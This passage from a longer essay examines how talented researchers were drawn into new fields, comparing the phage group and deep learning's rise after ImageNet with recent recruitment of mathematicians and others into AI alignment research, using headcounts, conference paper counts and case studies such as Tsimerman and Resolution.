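A fairer measure would use what people could have known at the time, such as each member's earlier papers and reputation. On that basis, Delbrück was a star by the end of 1946, when four institutions were competing to hire him, and Szilard and Weigle were established scientists when they arrived. Most of the others were promising at best. Talented people may have recognised one another before the rest of the world did, or an excellent problem, good teaching and close criticism may have made them excellent. Cold Spring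 Harbor Laboratory's annual report, *CSHL AR 1968* (1968), gives some support to the second explanation, claiming that many distinguished scientists took the summer courses before their famous discoveries and often learned there "what was important to do".

The more serious problem is that historians chose the phage group because it succeeded. Other small, talented groups must have worked on unusual problems in the 1940s without attracting anyone. Mullins thought that most groups fail to affect the course of science, but there is no list of them to compare with the phage group. If ten equally dense groups failed for every one that founded a field, density would be a poor predictor of growth, however important it looks in the successful case.

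Delbrück's later career provides a comparison. In the early 1950s he became interested in how living things sense the world, and chose to study how a fungus called *Phycomyces* grows towards light. From 1965 he organised eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long, which attracted more than 100 people in total. He was now far more famous than when he started the phage course at the same laboratory, yet *Phycomyces* never became the basis of a new discipline. Evidently his reputation still attracted people to workshops, but it could not make the fungus as productive a subject as phages had been. The comparison is imperfect because he was older and ambitious young biologists now had many other subjects to choose from.

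A better test would start with records made before anyone knew which groups would succeed. The Rockefeller Foundation's grant files from 1933 to 1951 might be suitable, because Weaver funded many kinds of work at the border of physics, chemistry and biology. A historian could rate each group's members by what they had published when the grant began, then count how many established scientists joined over the next ten years. Groups that nobody joined would be as informative as Delbrück's.

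## What drew researchers into deep learning?

Deep learning is easier to study than early molecular biology because conference papers and employment records cover both the people who joined the field and those who ignored it. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a computer program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The main ideas were available by the late 1980s but had only a modest following until 2013, when research on them suddenly expanded. Companies then hired many of the leading academics.

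### A small group with an unpopular method

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of deep learning through interviews, archives and publication counts. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland revived interest in neural networks after a long period of neglect. A small circle of collaborators, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, kept working on them, but by the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. Neural networks were slow to train and needed much trial and error, and nobody could guarantee that training had found the best solution. Rival methods were about as accurate and some had better mathematical theory, so an established researcher lost little by ignoring neural networks.

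Hinton found support at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds groups of researchers from different universities. He told CIFAR that he had moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he and several collaborators persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he led until 2013. The programme aimed to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). CIFAR's *Our Story* lists computer scientists, neuroscientists, biologists, physicists, electrical engineers and psychologists among the programme's members.

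About 15 people came to the meeting in Vancouver where the group asked for money. CIFAR gave them about $10 million over ten years, when hardly anyone else would fund such work. Split equally, that was less than $70,000 a year each, which could not have paid for their research careers. Like the phage researchers, they depended mainly on posts in established departments.

Hinton was the group's obvious leader. Mel Silverman, the physician who recommended the programme to CIFAR, noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke. But Bengio and LeCun had been working on neural networks long before 2004, so the programme did not have to persuade them to take up the subject. Sandusky also names Andrew Ng and Max Welling among the researchers the programme drew in early. CIFAR published this account to celebrate Hinton's Nobel Prize, so it emphasises members who later became famous and makes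 the early group look more distinguished than it did at the time.

In 2005 the programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 students chosen by competition. The school has since produced more than 2,700 alumni. At 28 students a year, it would have produced only about 560 in twenty years, so most of the alumni attended after it expanded.

In 2004, the CIFAR programme brought together some of the strongest researchers in neural networks, eight years before the subject became popular. In Koch and Peterson's estimates, which cover 1993 to 2018, the great increase in neural network publications came in 2013. This delay suggests that talent density alone was not enough to attract many researchers to the field.

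### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and by 2012 it held about 1.3 million of them. Researchers competed each year to write the program that identified their contents with the fewest mistakes. In 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's.

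The network was almost the same in design as one LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, while LeCun's network had about 10,000. Krizhevsky and his colleagues could train a network this large because they used graphics chips, which were developed for video games and do many calculations at once. Ng and his students had already shown that these chips greatly sped up training. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières also link the revival of neural networks to massive data and greater computing power.

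Members of Hinton's small circle supplied the network design, an early demonstration of the graphics chips and the program that won the ImageNet contest. Talent density may have helped produce that result, even though it had not attracted many researchers beforehand. However, the ImageNet data came from computer vision researchers outside the circle, and the chips came from a company that sold them to gamers.

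Field size is a poor explanation for deep learning's growth in 2013. Before then, several rival methods had more users than neural networks, and they had eminent researchers too. Newcomers drawn by size would have chosen one of those methods. But Koch and Peterson found that publications on the rival methods stayed roughly level after 2013, while research on deep learning grew very quickly. Size may have mattered more later, once deep learning had most of the jobs and readers.

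Researchers entered deep learning slowly for years, and then their numbers rose suddenly, a pattern that resembles Granovetter's threshold model. The trigger seems to have been a research result rather than the arrival of a famous person, since Hinton had already been working on neural networks and publicly arguing for them for decades.

### Why a shared test changed people's minds

A benchmark, such as ImageNet, is a test that scores everyone on the same data so that results can be compared. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning". In his view, people started to change their minds only after striking results on a benchmark they broadly understood, and without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years.

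A benchmark lets outsiders see that a method works even if they can't judge the theory behind it. A vision researcher who thought neural networks were inelegant could still read the ImageNet scores. Benchmarks also make it clear to newcomers what counts as a contribution. They can take the best existing program, change part of it and see whether the score improves. Koch and Peterson argue that this allowed AI to absorb new talent quickly. They also think benchmarks narrowed the field, because small improvements to the leading method became the safest career choice.

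An earlier case supports the view that benchmarks can change a field. In 1987 DARPA, the American military research agency, held a contest between two programs for transcribing speech. One followed rules written by experts, and the other used a statistical model, an approach that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly. Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical approach won easily. Statistical methods then spread through AI.

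This happened during an "AI winter", when funding was scarce and companies were not offering enormous salaries to attract researchers. High pay therefore cannot explain why AI researchers accepted statistical methods, though the contestants did want DARPA's grants. This episode is the best evidence in this history that visible results can change what researchers work on without a hiring boom. But it shows only that methods changed across a field, not that the most eminent researchers changed first.

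Doing reasonably well on a benchmark isn't enough to attract researchers to a method. Researchers had tested neural networks on shared benchmarks since the 1990s, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks did about as well as rival methods, and most researchers stayed with the methods they knew. On ImageNet, a much harder problem, neural networks beat other methods by a very large margin.

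Some researchers still objected to deep learning's lack of theory. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at the NeurIPS conference for ten-year-old work on a rival method, and used their speech to compare deep learning to "alchemy". LeCun replied angrily that ignoring a working method because nobody yet understands it is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. By then the objection had little effect on the field's growth, but it may have kept away some mathematicians and statisticians who valued proofs above benchmark scores.

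### How quickly did established researchers follow?

The citation penalty that Bao and colleagues found for staying close to earlier work took years to appear, which helps to explain why productive machine learning researchers were slow to change direction. Between 2013 and 2015 the penalty was close to zero, but by 2022 work that scored 10 points higher on their 100-point similarity scale ranked almost 3 percentile points lower in citations. An established researcher could therefore wait several years without much harm. Those who moved in 2013 must have been motivated by what they expected or by interest in the problem, since staying had not yet hurt citations much.

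People already working on similar subjects had an advantage. Bao and colleagues ranked researchers by how close their work had been to deep learning before 2013, then compared those just above and just below the median. The slightly closer group later published about 0.16 more papers a year at the two main conferences. Teams that published just after 2013 had usually worked together before, and over the next few years they took on more new co-authors. This suggests experienced insiders brought in newcomers, much as Delbrück and Luria did through their summer course.

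Newcomers also had somewhere to publish. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which published 5,163 papers in its first ten years. Within a few years it was one of the three most influential conferences in machine learning, and the older two had begun to publish more on the same topics. Jobs and places to publish were growing quickly in deep learning, unlike in American mathematics after the Soviet influx, so a strong newcomer was less of a threat to researchers already in the field.

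The number of researchers from the original sample who published at the two older conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then slowly recovered. Part of this fall was inevitable, because nobody could enter the sample after 2012 and some people always drop out. Those who dropped out also tended to be junior and to have published less. The fall is therefore poor evidence that deep learning drove out the old field's top researchers.

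It is harder to tell whether established researchers in computer vision, speech and language each waited for a success in their own area. The ImageNet result was a success in vision, and research on neural networks grew immediately afterwards, as one would expect if vision researchers had been waiting for it. But Koch and Peterson count publications across AI as a whole, and mention similar trends on other vision tests and in language research. Bao's sample comes from general machine learning conferences. A proper test would compare the year each established researcher in these three areas first used a neural network with the year neural networks first clearly outperformed other methods in that area. If language researchers moved soon after 2012, success in a neighbouring subject was enough, but if they waited for better results on language, outsiders evidently want proof that a method works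 on their own problems.

### Professors leave for companies

Companies were interested in neural networks before the ImageNet result. Google started the Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and trained large networks there on about 16,000 processors. In 2013 it bought the small company that Hinton had founded with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and all three joined Google. Facebook hired LeCun that year to start an AI laboratory, and Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014.

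Many other academics followed. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who took up work in industry between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, compared with 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. About two-thirds had tenure, and 43% worked on deep learning. The true number is probably higher, because a check of four universities suggested that the search found only about 71% of their AI professors.

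The professors who left accounted for a growing share of the citations to their universities' AI faculty. At universities that lost at least one AI professor in a given year, that share rose from about 5% between 2005 and 2011 to almost 19% by 2018, perhaps partly because more people left at once.

Gofman and Jin found no sign that these departures reduced the number of prestigious AI fellowship winners who enrolled for doctorates at the universities the professors left. If strong students follow strong professors, that number should have fallen. In evolutionary biology, by contrast, the quality of new recruits fell after a star left. The AI departures may have had less effect because 70 of the 211 professors kept a university post, or because students saw the departures as a sign that an AI doctorate led to good jobs. Gofman and Jin could also have missed a moderate effect, because there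 are few such fellowships.

When a university lost more of its tenured AI professors, students who graduated four to six years later founded fewer AI companies, and those companies raised less money. The effect was strongest for students with a master's degree or doctorate and when the departing professors worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin think this happened because the students had learned less about AI. Losing good professors also harmed students in Germany after 1933.

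### What did industry offer?

Pay is the easiest attraction to measure. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers with government employment records. The table gives 99th-percentile earnings, which only the best-paid 1% exceed, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
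| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | About $1.55 million |

The gap grew about fivefold in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in general. Over the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of university AI researchers who left each year for other employers rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001.

These figures describe AI researchers in general more than stars. The study counts every published author whose most common subject is AI, including some doctoral students. Many of those leaving universities may therefore have been students starting their first permanent job. The best-paid researchers also aren't necessarily the best scientists, since a manager can out-earn a more accomplished colleague.

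Researchers who left for industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities and obtained far more patents, but they published about 65% fewer papers a year. This resembles the trade-off between pay and freedom to publish that Stern found among biologists. Leading AI companies made this trade-off less severe by letting their researchers publish. Koch and Peterson report that companies normally published papers and released their programs and test data during the 2010s. An academic could therefore join one and remain visible in the field.

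Computing power is another likely attraction, since university researchers who wanted to train the largest models had few options outside industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it one simple reason researchers moved to industry, and reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

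In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that improves greatly with more data and computing power. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of university AI researchers under 40 moving to large, old companies each year then rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6%. This is consistent with researchers wanting access to large computers, which big companies were more likely to own.

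However, the study defines a large, old company as one with at least 1,000 employees that is at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. If the records date Google from its founding, moves to Google switched from the younger category to the old one just after the transformer appeared. The reclassification cannot explain the whole change, because total departures also rose, but it makes the link with computing power less certain. Facebook, founded in 2004, had enormous computing resources but was still in the younger category when the data ended in 2021.

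Large companies also paid well and employed other leading researchers, so those who moved to Google may have wanted money, computers or colleagues. Google and DeepMind hired 22 of the professors in Gofman and Jin's sample, more than Amazon (16) or Microsoft (12). But Morgan Stanley, American Express and JP Morgan also hired AI professors, and none of these companies was known for a large group of AI stars. Those moves are more likely to reflect pay or interesting data than talent density.

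A funder could separate these motives by giving randomly chosen AI professors access to a very large computer without raising their salaries. If they then left for industry less often than professors who weren't chosen, computing power must have been part of the attraction. Comparing them with professors who received a raise of the same value would show whether computing power or salary mattered more.

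### Companies bidding for the same people

The employment records end in 2021, before the most intense bidding for individual researchers. In 2025 Meta made very large offers to recruit people for its new superintelligence lab, mostly from other AI companies. Such moves are weak evidence about what brings people into a field because, as with star hires in evolutionary biology, nearly everyone involved was already in it. They can show why a specialist chooses one employer over another. Leading AI companies all have powerful computers and strong researchers, so a rival hiring from them may have to compete on pay.

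A researcher's refusal of an enormous offer can be more informative than an acceptance, because the money alone would explain accepting, even if the researcher also liked the new colleagues. A researcher who refuses must value something about the current job more, such as its colleagues or purpose, or expect shares in the current company to become worth even more.

Companies may also hire researchers they do not urgently need. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* discusses the complaint that AI companies hoard researchers, including by paying some to stay home for a period instead of joining a rival. It warns against assuming that the motive must be monopoly. If hoarding is common, stars cluster at one company partly because it wanted to keep them from competitors, and not only because they wanted to work there.

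By 2026 AI companies were also recruiting established academics from other subjects, including mathematicians. Jewish World Review reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas joined Google. It lists the attractions as data, computing resources, better pay, possible shares in the company and the chance to work on a problem that many people consider urgent. All three are on leave from their universities and can return if the work disappoints them, so companies can attract established academics who would not give up tenure to join them.

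## Who has moved into alignment research, and why?

Not all established academics who join AI companies work on alignment. Few people work on alignment full-time, although the number of papers about it has grown enormously since 2019.

### How many people work on it?

A 2025 headcount found about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research, which includes alignment. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. The same author's earlier count gave about 300 for 2022. Another 500 FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, up from 100 in 2022. For comparison, OpenAI had about 3,000 employees.

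The author listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and made an informed guess at each one's headcount from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. At the large AI companies, the count covers only full-time safety teams, so it omits occasional contributors. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, not the 30 on the list. The list also included one organisation twice, which could have inflated the total by up to 7%. Another reader noticed that each revision had added people missed earlier, and suggested that the true figure might be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

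Doubling in three years means growing 26% a year, but the second list covers more organisations, so some of the increase comes from better counting. A trend fitted to the 2025 list gives 21% a year, which is probably too low because it counts each organisation at its current size from the year it began, even if it grew from one person to 30. At 21% a year, the field would have had about 730 technical FTEs in 2026.

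### Safety papers at the main conferences

A separate count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted them by title and abstract into four groups: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

| Year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety as a share of the total |
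|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The boundary between safety research and neighbouring fields is unclear, particularly for work on reliability. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, since researchers who want readers have reason to mention safety in their abstracts once the subject is popular. But the count leaves out blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much alignment research appears.

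Between 2022 and 2025, the number of dedicated safety staff doubled, while the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold. They can't plausibly have become eight times as productive, so other people must have written most of the additional papers. The papers' affiliations and acknowledgements support this. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text.

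The size of the field therefore depends on whether we count only the several hundred people whose job is safety, or also the much larger number of machine learning researchers who sometimes publish on it. A famous newcomer who wants colleagues to talk to every day will care mostly about the first group, while one who wants readers will care about both. Neither count measures how good the researchers are, so we can't use them to tell whether talent density has risen or fallen.

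### Jacob Tsimerman

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and announced at a press conference that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. He told the Toronto Star that he considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought a machine learning lab was the best place for him to work on it (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*).

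He turned to AI safety before he joined OpenAI. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, a mathematician already working in the field, published a paper on ways that AI could lead to the deaths of most or all of humanity. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile written before the OpenAI announcement, describes him as having already shifted his research towards safety. OpenAI's attractions may explain why he chose to work there, but they explain much less about why he took up safety research.

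His choice of a company also has several possible explanations. A lab has unreleased models to study and engineers who understand them, and someone inside it may be able to influence what it builds. Of these attractions, only the engineers relate to talent density. Pay may have mattered too, because AI companies offer much more than universities. He does not seem to have joined out of enthusiasm for faster progress, since within a week of the announcement he publicly welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies called for the means to pause or slow AI development.

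Mathematics was also becoming less attractive to him. He told Quanta Magazine that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared training them for a career that might not exist. He most enjoys solving a hard mathematical problem before anyone else, and he doubted that the work would mean as much to him if machines could always do it first.

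The timing of the medal may have made leaving easier. Tsimerman had spent about two years choosing projects for their value to the prize committee and giving up side projects he found more fun. At 38, he was in his last round of eligibility, and mathematics had no greater award for him to win. As a teenager, he had retired from mathematical competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Borjas and Doran found that earlier Fields Medallists also spent more time on unfamiliar topics after the award, though probably few left mathematics altogether.

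He did not expect to enjoy the new subject more. A New Scientist reporter who interviewed him writes in the newsletter Ultracold's *World’s Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me* that he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics but felt compelled by the size of the risks. The podcast TOE (2026) describes him as grieving over a departure from academia that he intends to be temporary. Albion Lawrence, by contrast, moved from string theory to oceanography and was having more fun there. A person who moves out of a sense of duty has less reason to compare fields than someone who moves for enjoyment, who may go wherever the problems and colleagues are best.

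His plans had changed by September. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI and would now be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring mathematicians to the San Francisco Bay Area. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* adds that he co-founded the institute and that it has no ties to a company. Neither article mentions whether he still works at OpenAI, so he may have left after only weeks or may be doing both jobs. Either way, he kept his professorship, as the economists who joined Anthropic and Google did, which made the move less risky than the headlines suggested.

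He also told Be Giant that the institute had no interest in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped", though he had told Quanta Magazine that when he is deep in a problem, "you just want to win". If he really would be happy to be scooped, the competition for credit that should keep stars apart would have little effect on him in this field. That attitude is easier for a Fields Medallist than for a postdoctoral researcher who needs a job.

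### Aaronson, Schulman, Bengio and Hinton

Another eminent theorist went to OpenAI for this purpose before Tsimerman. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for quantum computing, took leave to join its safety researchers in the summer of 2022. He had followed the debate about AI risk for years without working on it, but he explained in a lecture that autumn that language models had now given safety researchers something to experiment on. He also knew people in the field, including his former student Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI.

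Aaronson's best-known project there was a watermark, a way of choosing a model's words so that a hidden statistical pattern can later identify the text as machine-written. He planned to stay for a year but stayed for two, then returned to his university. His case shows that not every announced move is a permanent gain to the field, though two years of an eminent theorist's time is still a lot for a field of a few hundred people.

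John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a reason much closer to talent density. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus on alignment and work with people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. About six months later he left Anthropic too and joined a start-up, so good colleagues may have drawn him there but were not enough to keep him. He was already an AI researcher, so he also had far less to learn than a number theorist would.

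The deep learning pioneers Bengio and Hinton both publicly expressed alarm about AI in the spring of 2023. Bengio turned his research towards safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, but he did not take up alignment research, saying that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. His advocacy may still attract other researchers to the field.

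| Researcher | Year | Main reason given | Safety papers that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2022 | There was now something to experiment on | 48 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Alarm about the speed of AI progress | 101 |
| John Schulman | 2024 | To focus on alignment among committed colleagues | 370 |
| Jacob Tsimerman | 2026 | The importance of the problem | 999, without NeurIPS |

None of the four named the size of the field as a reason, and only Schulman stressed colleagues. Their statements suggest that the problem itself mattered more to them than talent density or field size, but the statements may be incomplete. People announcing a new job have more reason to talk about its importance than its salary, and they may not notice everything that influenced them. For example, a researcher may take a problem seriously only because a few hundred others have made it respectable, and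 still describe the decision as being about the problem.

The sample is also very small and includes only people whose moves made news. Top researchers who considered alignment but stayed in their own fields rarely announce it. If ten of them stayed because alignment was too small for their students to find jobs, that would be evidence that field size matters, but a list of public moves would not include them.

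### Did famous recruits cause the growth?

Bengio and Hinton spoke out about AI risk in spring 2023, and the number of safety papers then rose from 101 that year to 370 in 2024. The total number of papers accepted at the three conferences rose by 35%. If safety papers had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 136 in 2024, so the conferences' overall growth doesn't explain more than 230 of them.

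Bengio and Hinton may not be the reason so many others moved into safety research, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. These systems alarmed many people besides the two pioneers. They also made safety research easier, because anyone could now test a powerful model for bad behaviour, and other companies soon released models whose inner workings outsiders could examine. Interpretability, the study of those inner workings, has since become the largest category of safety paper, with 657 of the 2,328. The same advance could have drawn in both the pioneers and the other researchers, much as the financial crisis probably moved many economists at once.

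Most of the growth in papers came before any Fields Medallist joined, so prominent mathematicians did not start it. They entered a field that was already growing fast, had money to hire them and dealt with a technology that was changing their own subject. Any of these could have attracted them, and because all three became stronger at about the same time, the order of events doesn't show which did.

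### Pressure to leave mathematics

Younger mathematicians have more to fear from AI than Tsimerman does, because they still need permanent jobs. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers compete for a limited number of posts and grants, and they stand out mainly by publishing results. In an online discussion of Tsimerman's move, one commenter expected AI to force many of them out of academia, and wondered whether governments would stop paying for research that AI can do. Another, a mathematician whose strength is problem solving, was worried to see AI begin to overtake people at it. It is unclear from a few comments how common these fears are.

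Mathematicians who leave the field because they fear for their careers can go into finance, software or other research at AI companies, as well as alignment. But if the fear is widespread, many of them have less to lose by changing field than they did a year ago. By Borjas and Doran's reasoning, a weaker incentive should then be enough to move them. It would therefore be harder to infer from their moves in 2026 what would attract leading researchers when their careers seem more secure.

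Not all of the most eminent mathematicians have drawn Tsimerman's conclusion. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, agrees that AI can now solve major open problems in many areas of the subject. He published the statement as one of 25 Fields Medallists who object to how AI companies are pursuing such results. He told the reporter behind Ultracold that mathematicians should put more emphasis on creating knowledge and less on proving theorems, and should organise to defend their profession. Tao and Tsimerman both think that AI has thrown mathematics into crisis, but Tao is trying to reform the subject, while Tsimerman has left it, at least for now. Whether a mathematician moves to alignment may therefore depend as much on what they value in mathematics as on what alignment offers, since someone who mainly wants to understand things loses less when a machine finds the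 proof first.

### Joining an AI company without thinking about the risks

Many of the mathematicians who do leave may not be going into alignment. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post by an academic mathematician on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, claims that top mathematicians are joining OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes". "X-risk", or existential risk, here means the danger that AI could destroy humanity. The author is describing people who have run leading research groups for decades, and expects many more to follow.

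This is one person's impression, without names or numbers, and the author has a stake in the matter, having tried to persuade colleagues that the danger is real. The author knew of no other academic mathematician besides Tsimerman who wrote about it, but another replied with a collection of open safety problems for mathematicians. Still, the author is well placed to hear what colleagues talk about when they decide to leave. If the impression is even partly right, counting mathematicians who join AI companies as recruits to alignment will badly overstate the field's appeal.

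The conversations the author describes led about 20 acquaintances to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. The author thinks it would be much easier to talk mathematicians out of joining an AI company than into alignment research, and doubts that the method would work as well on strangers, because it relies on existing trust. This fits the experience of physicists such as Larry Abbott, who moved into biology with the help of someone they had met. A star's acquaintances may therefore be easier to recruit than the much larger number of people who know the star only by name.

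People replying to the post disagree about whether newcomers would help. One argues that the people with the best strategic judgement saw the problem early and joined first, so the average falls as the field grows. This claim applies talent density to judgement rather than research ability. Another commenter doubts that the average matters much, since in most organisations many technically able people defer to a few with better judgement, but neither commenter offers measurements.

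Others point to the problems themselves. One participant recalls that between about 2012 and 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, presented alignment as more a matter of mathematics than of programming, and tried to turn parts of it into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. It later largely gave up hope of completing its technical agenda in time. Two commenters, one of them a working mathematician, say many of the remaining problems are either too vague or too hard. One such problem is how a system should reason about what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false. Someone has to decide what a good answer would look like before anyone can prove a theorem about it.

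Tsimerman sees this differently. He told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" in that position. That may be true of a mathematician who, like him, has spent more than ten years on one conjecture, but his conjecture had a precise statement from the start, and he could tell when he had proved it. Early phage researchers had an even easier start because their virus gave clear results within an hour. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the main conferences are about agent foundations, the part of alignment that covers abstract questions about reasoning and goals. Agent foundations researchers often publish elsewhere, but a mathematician who looked for the subject at those conferences would find very little work to join.

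## Should alignment recruit a few leading researchers or many new ones?

Tsimerman took up AI safety because he thought it was the most important problem, but few eminent researchers are likely to make that move unprompted. People who want alignment to grow disagree about how to get more researchers of that caliber. Some would recruit a small number of exceptional researchers and have them work together. Others would train and fund as many capable newcomers as possible, and expect some of them to become exceptional.

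### Five million dollars for a year's work

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) is the boldest plan for recruiting a few leading researchers. It proposes paying people such as Fields Medallists, Nobel laureates and champion programmers about $5 million each to spend a year on alignment. They would first attend a two-week retreat, where they would read about alignment in the first week and meet alignment researchers in the second. Those who became interested would then be offered the year-long fellowship. Well-known universities would give the fellowship prestige. Colbourn expected mathematicians who care little about luxury to want the money for scholarships or institutes of their own.

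Colbourn spent a year discussing the plan but found nobody willing to run it. By the time the plan appeared in March 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Colbourn thought a worldwide halt to building such systems was more urgent.

One of Colbourn's own examples is discouraging. The Chinese technology company Huawei recruited four Fields Medallists, but all of them kept working in areas close to their earlier research. Similarly, the biomedical scientists in Myers's study were influenced far more by a subject's closeness to their own work than by the money on offer. Prestige may work better than money, because research topics grew faster after a prize. But a prize honours successful work on a topic, while this fellowship would honour people for succeeding elsewhere.

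Scott Aaronson's recruitment suggests a cheaper way to recruit leading researchers. Early in 2022 he wrote that only a fascinating technical problem would get him to work on alignment. Readers of his blog then asked him what it would take, Jan Leike of OpenAI made him a serious offer, and he accepted. Like the Simons fellows, he needed an opportunity more than a large sum of money.

### Resolution

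Resolution is a new non-profit that brings experienced alignment researchers together, mainly in Berkeley, California. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and from Timaeus, a small organisation that uses geometry and statistics to study how neural networks learn. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would be about 5% to 11% of the estimated 730 people in technical safety research in 2026.

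The money comes from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution, the grant is worth $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit norms, though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

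Its founders argue that science moves fastest when very talented people with different specialities talk regularly in the same building. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months will do so only six times before it arrives. The founders also expect their reputations to attract theorists. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

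Evolutionary biology departments attracted stronger recruits after hiring a star, and something similar may be happening in alignment. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces that Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and three others are joining to continue the kind of research that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began. But these people already worked on alignment, so recruiting them didn't enlarge the field, much as departments didn't enlarge evolutionary biology by hiring from one another.

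There is less evidence that gathering leading researchers will make them more productive. Waldinger found that good colleagues in the same department had no detectable effect on the output of established German professors, although losing a recent co-author did reduce it. Resolution wants its specialists to solve parts of one another's problems, which is closer to co-authorship than to working in the same department.

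In Germany, doctoral students gained most from strong departments. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, so it would give up the best-documented benefit of a dense group. Gillen's team intends to take on interns and junior researchers later. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced people who could start other groups.

### Thirty mathematicians for a semester

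Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute recruits eminent people from outside the field. Hemmadi reports that it has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from the people developing the most advanced models. The first full semester begins in January 2027. Even if a single group of 30 used the whole grant, it would cost about $333,000 a person, a fifteenth of what Colbourn proposed.

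The day after he announced his move to OpenAI, Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was using the medal's publicity to direct people into AI safety (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). A professor who knows him by reputation can now try the field for a few months without resigning.

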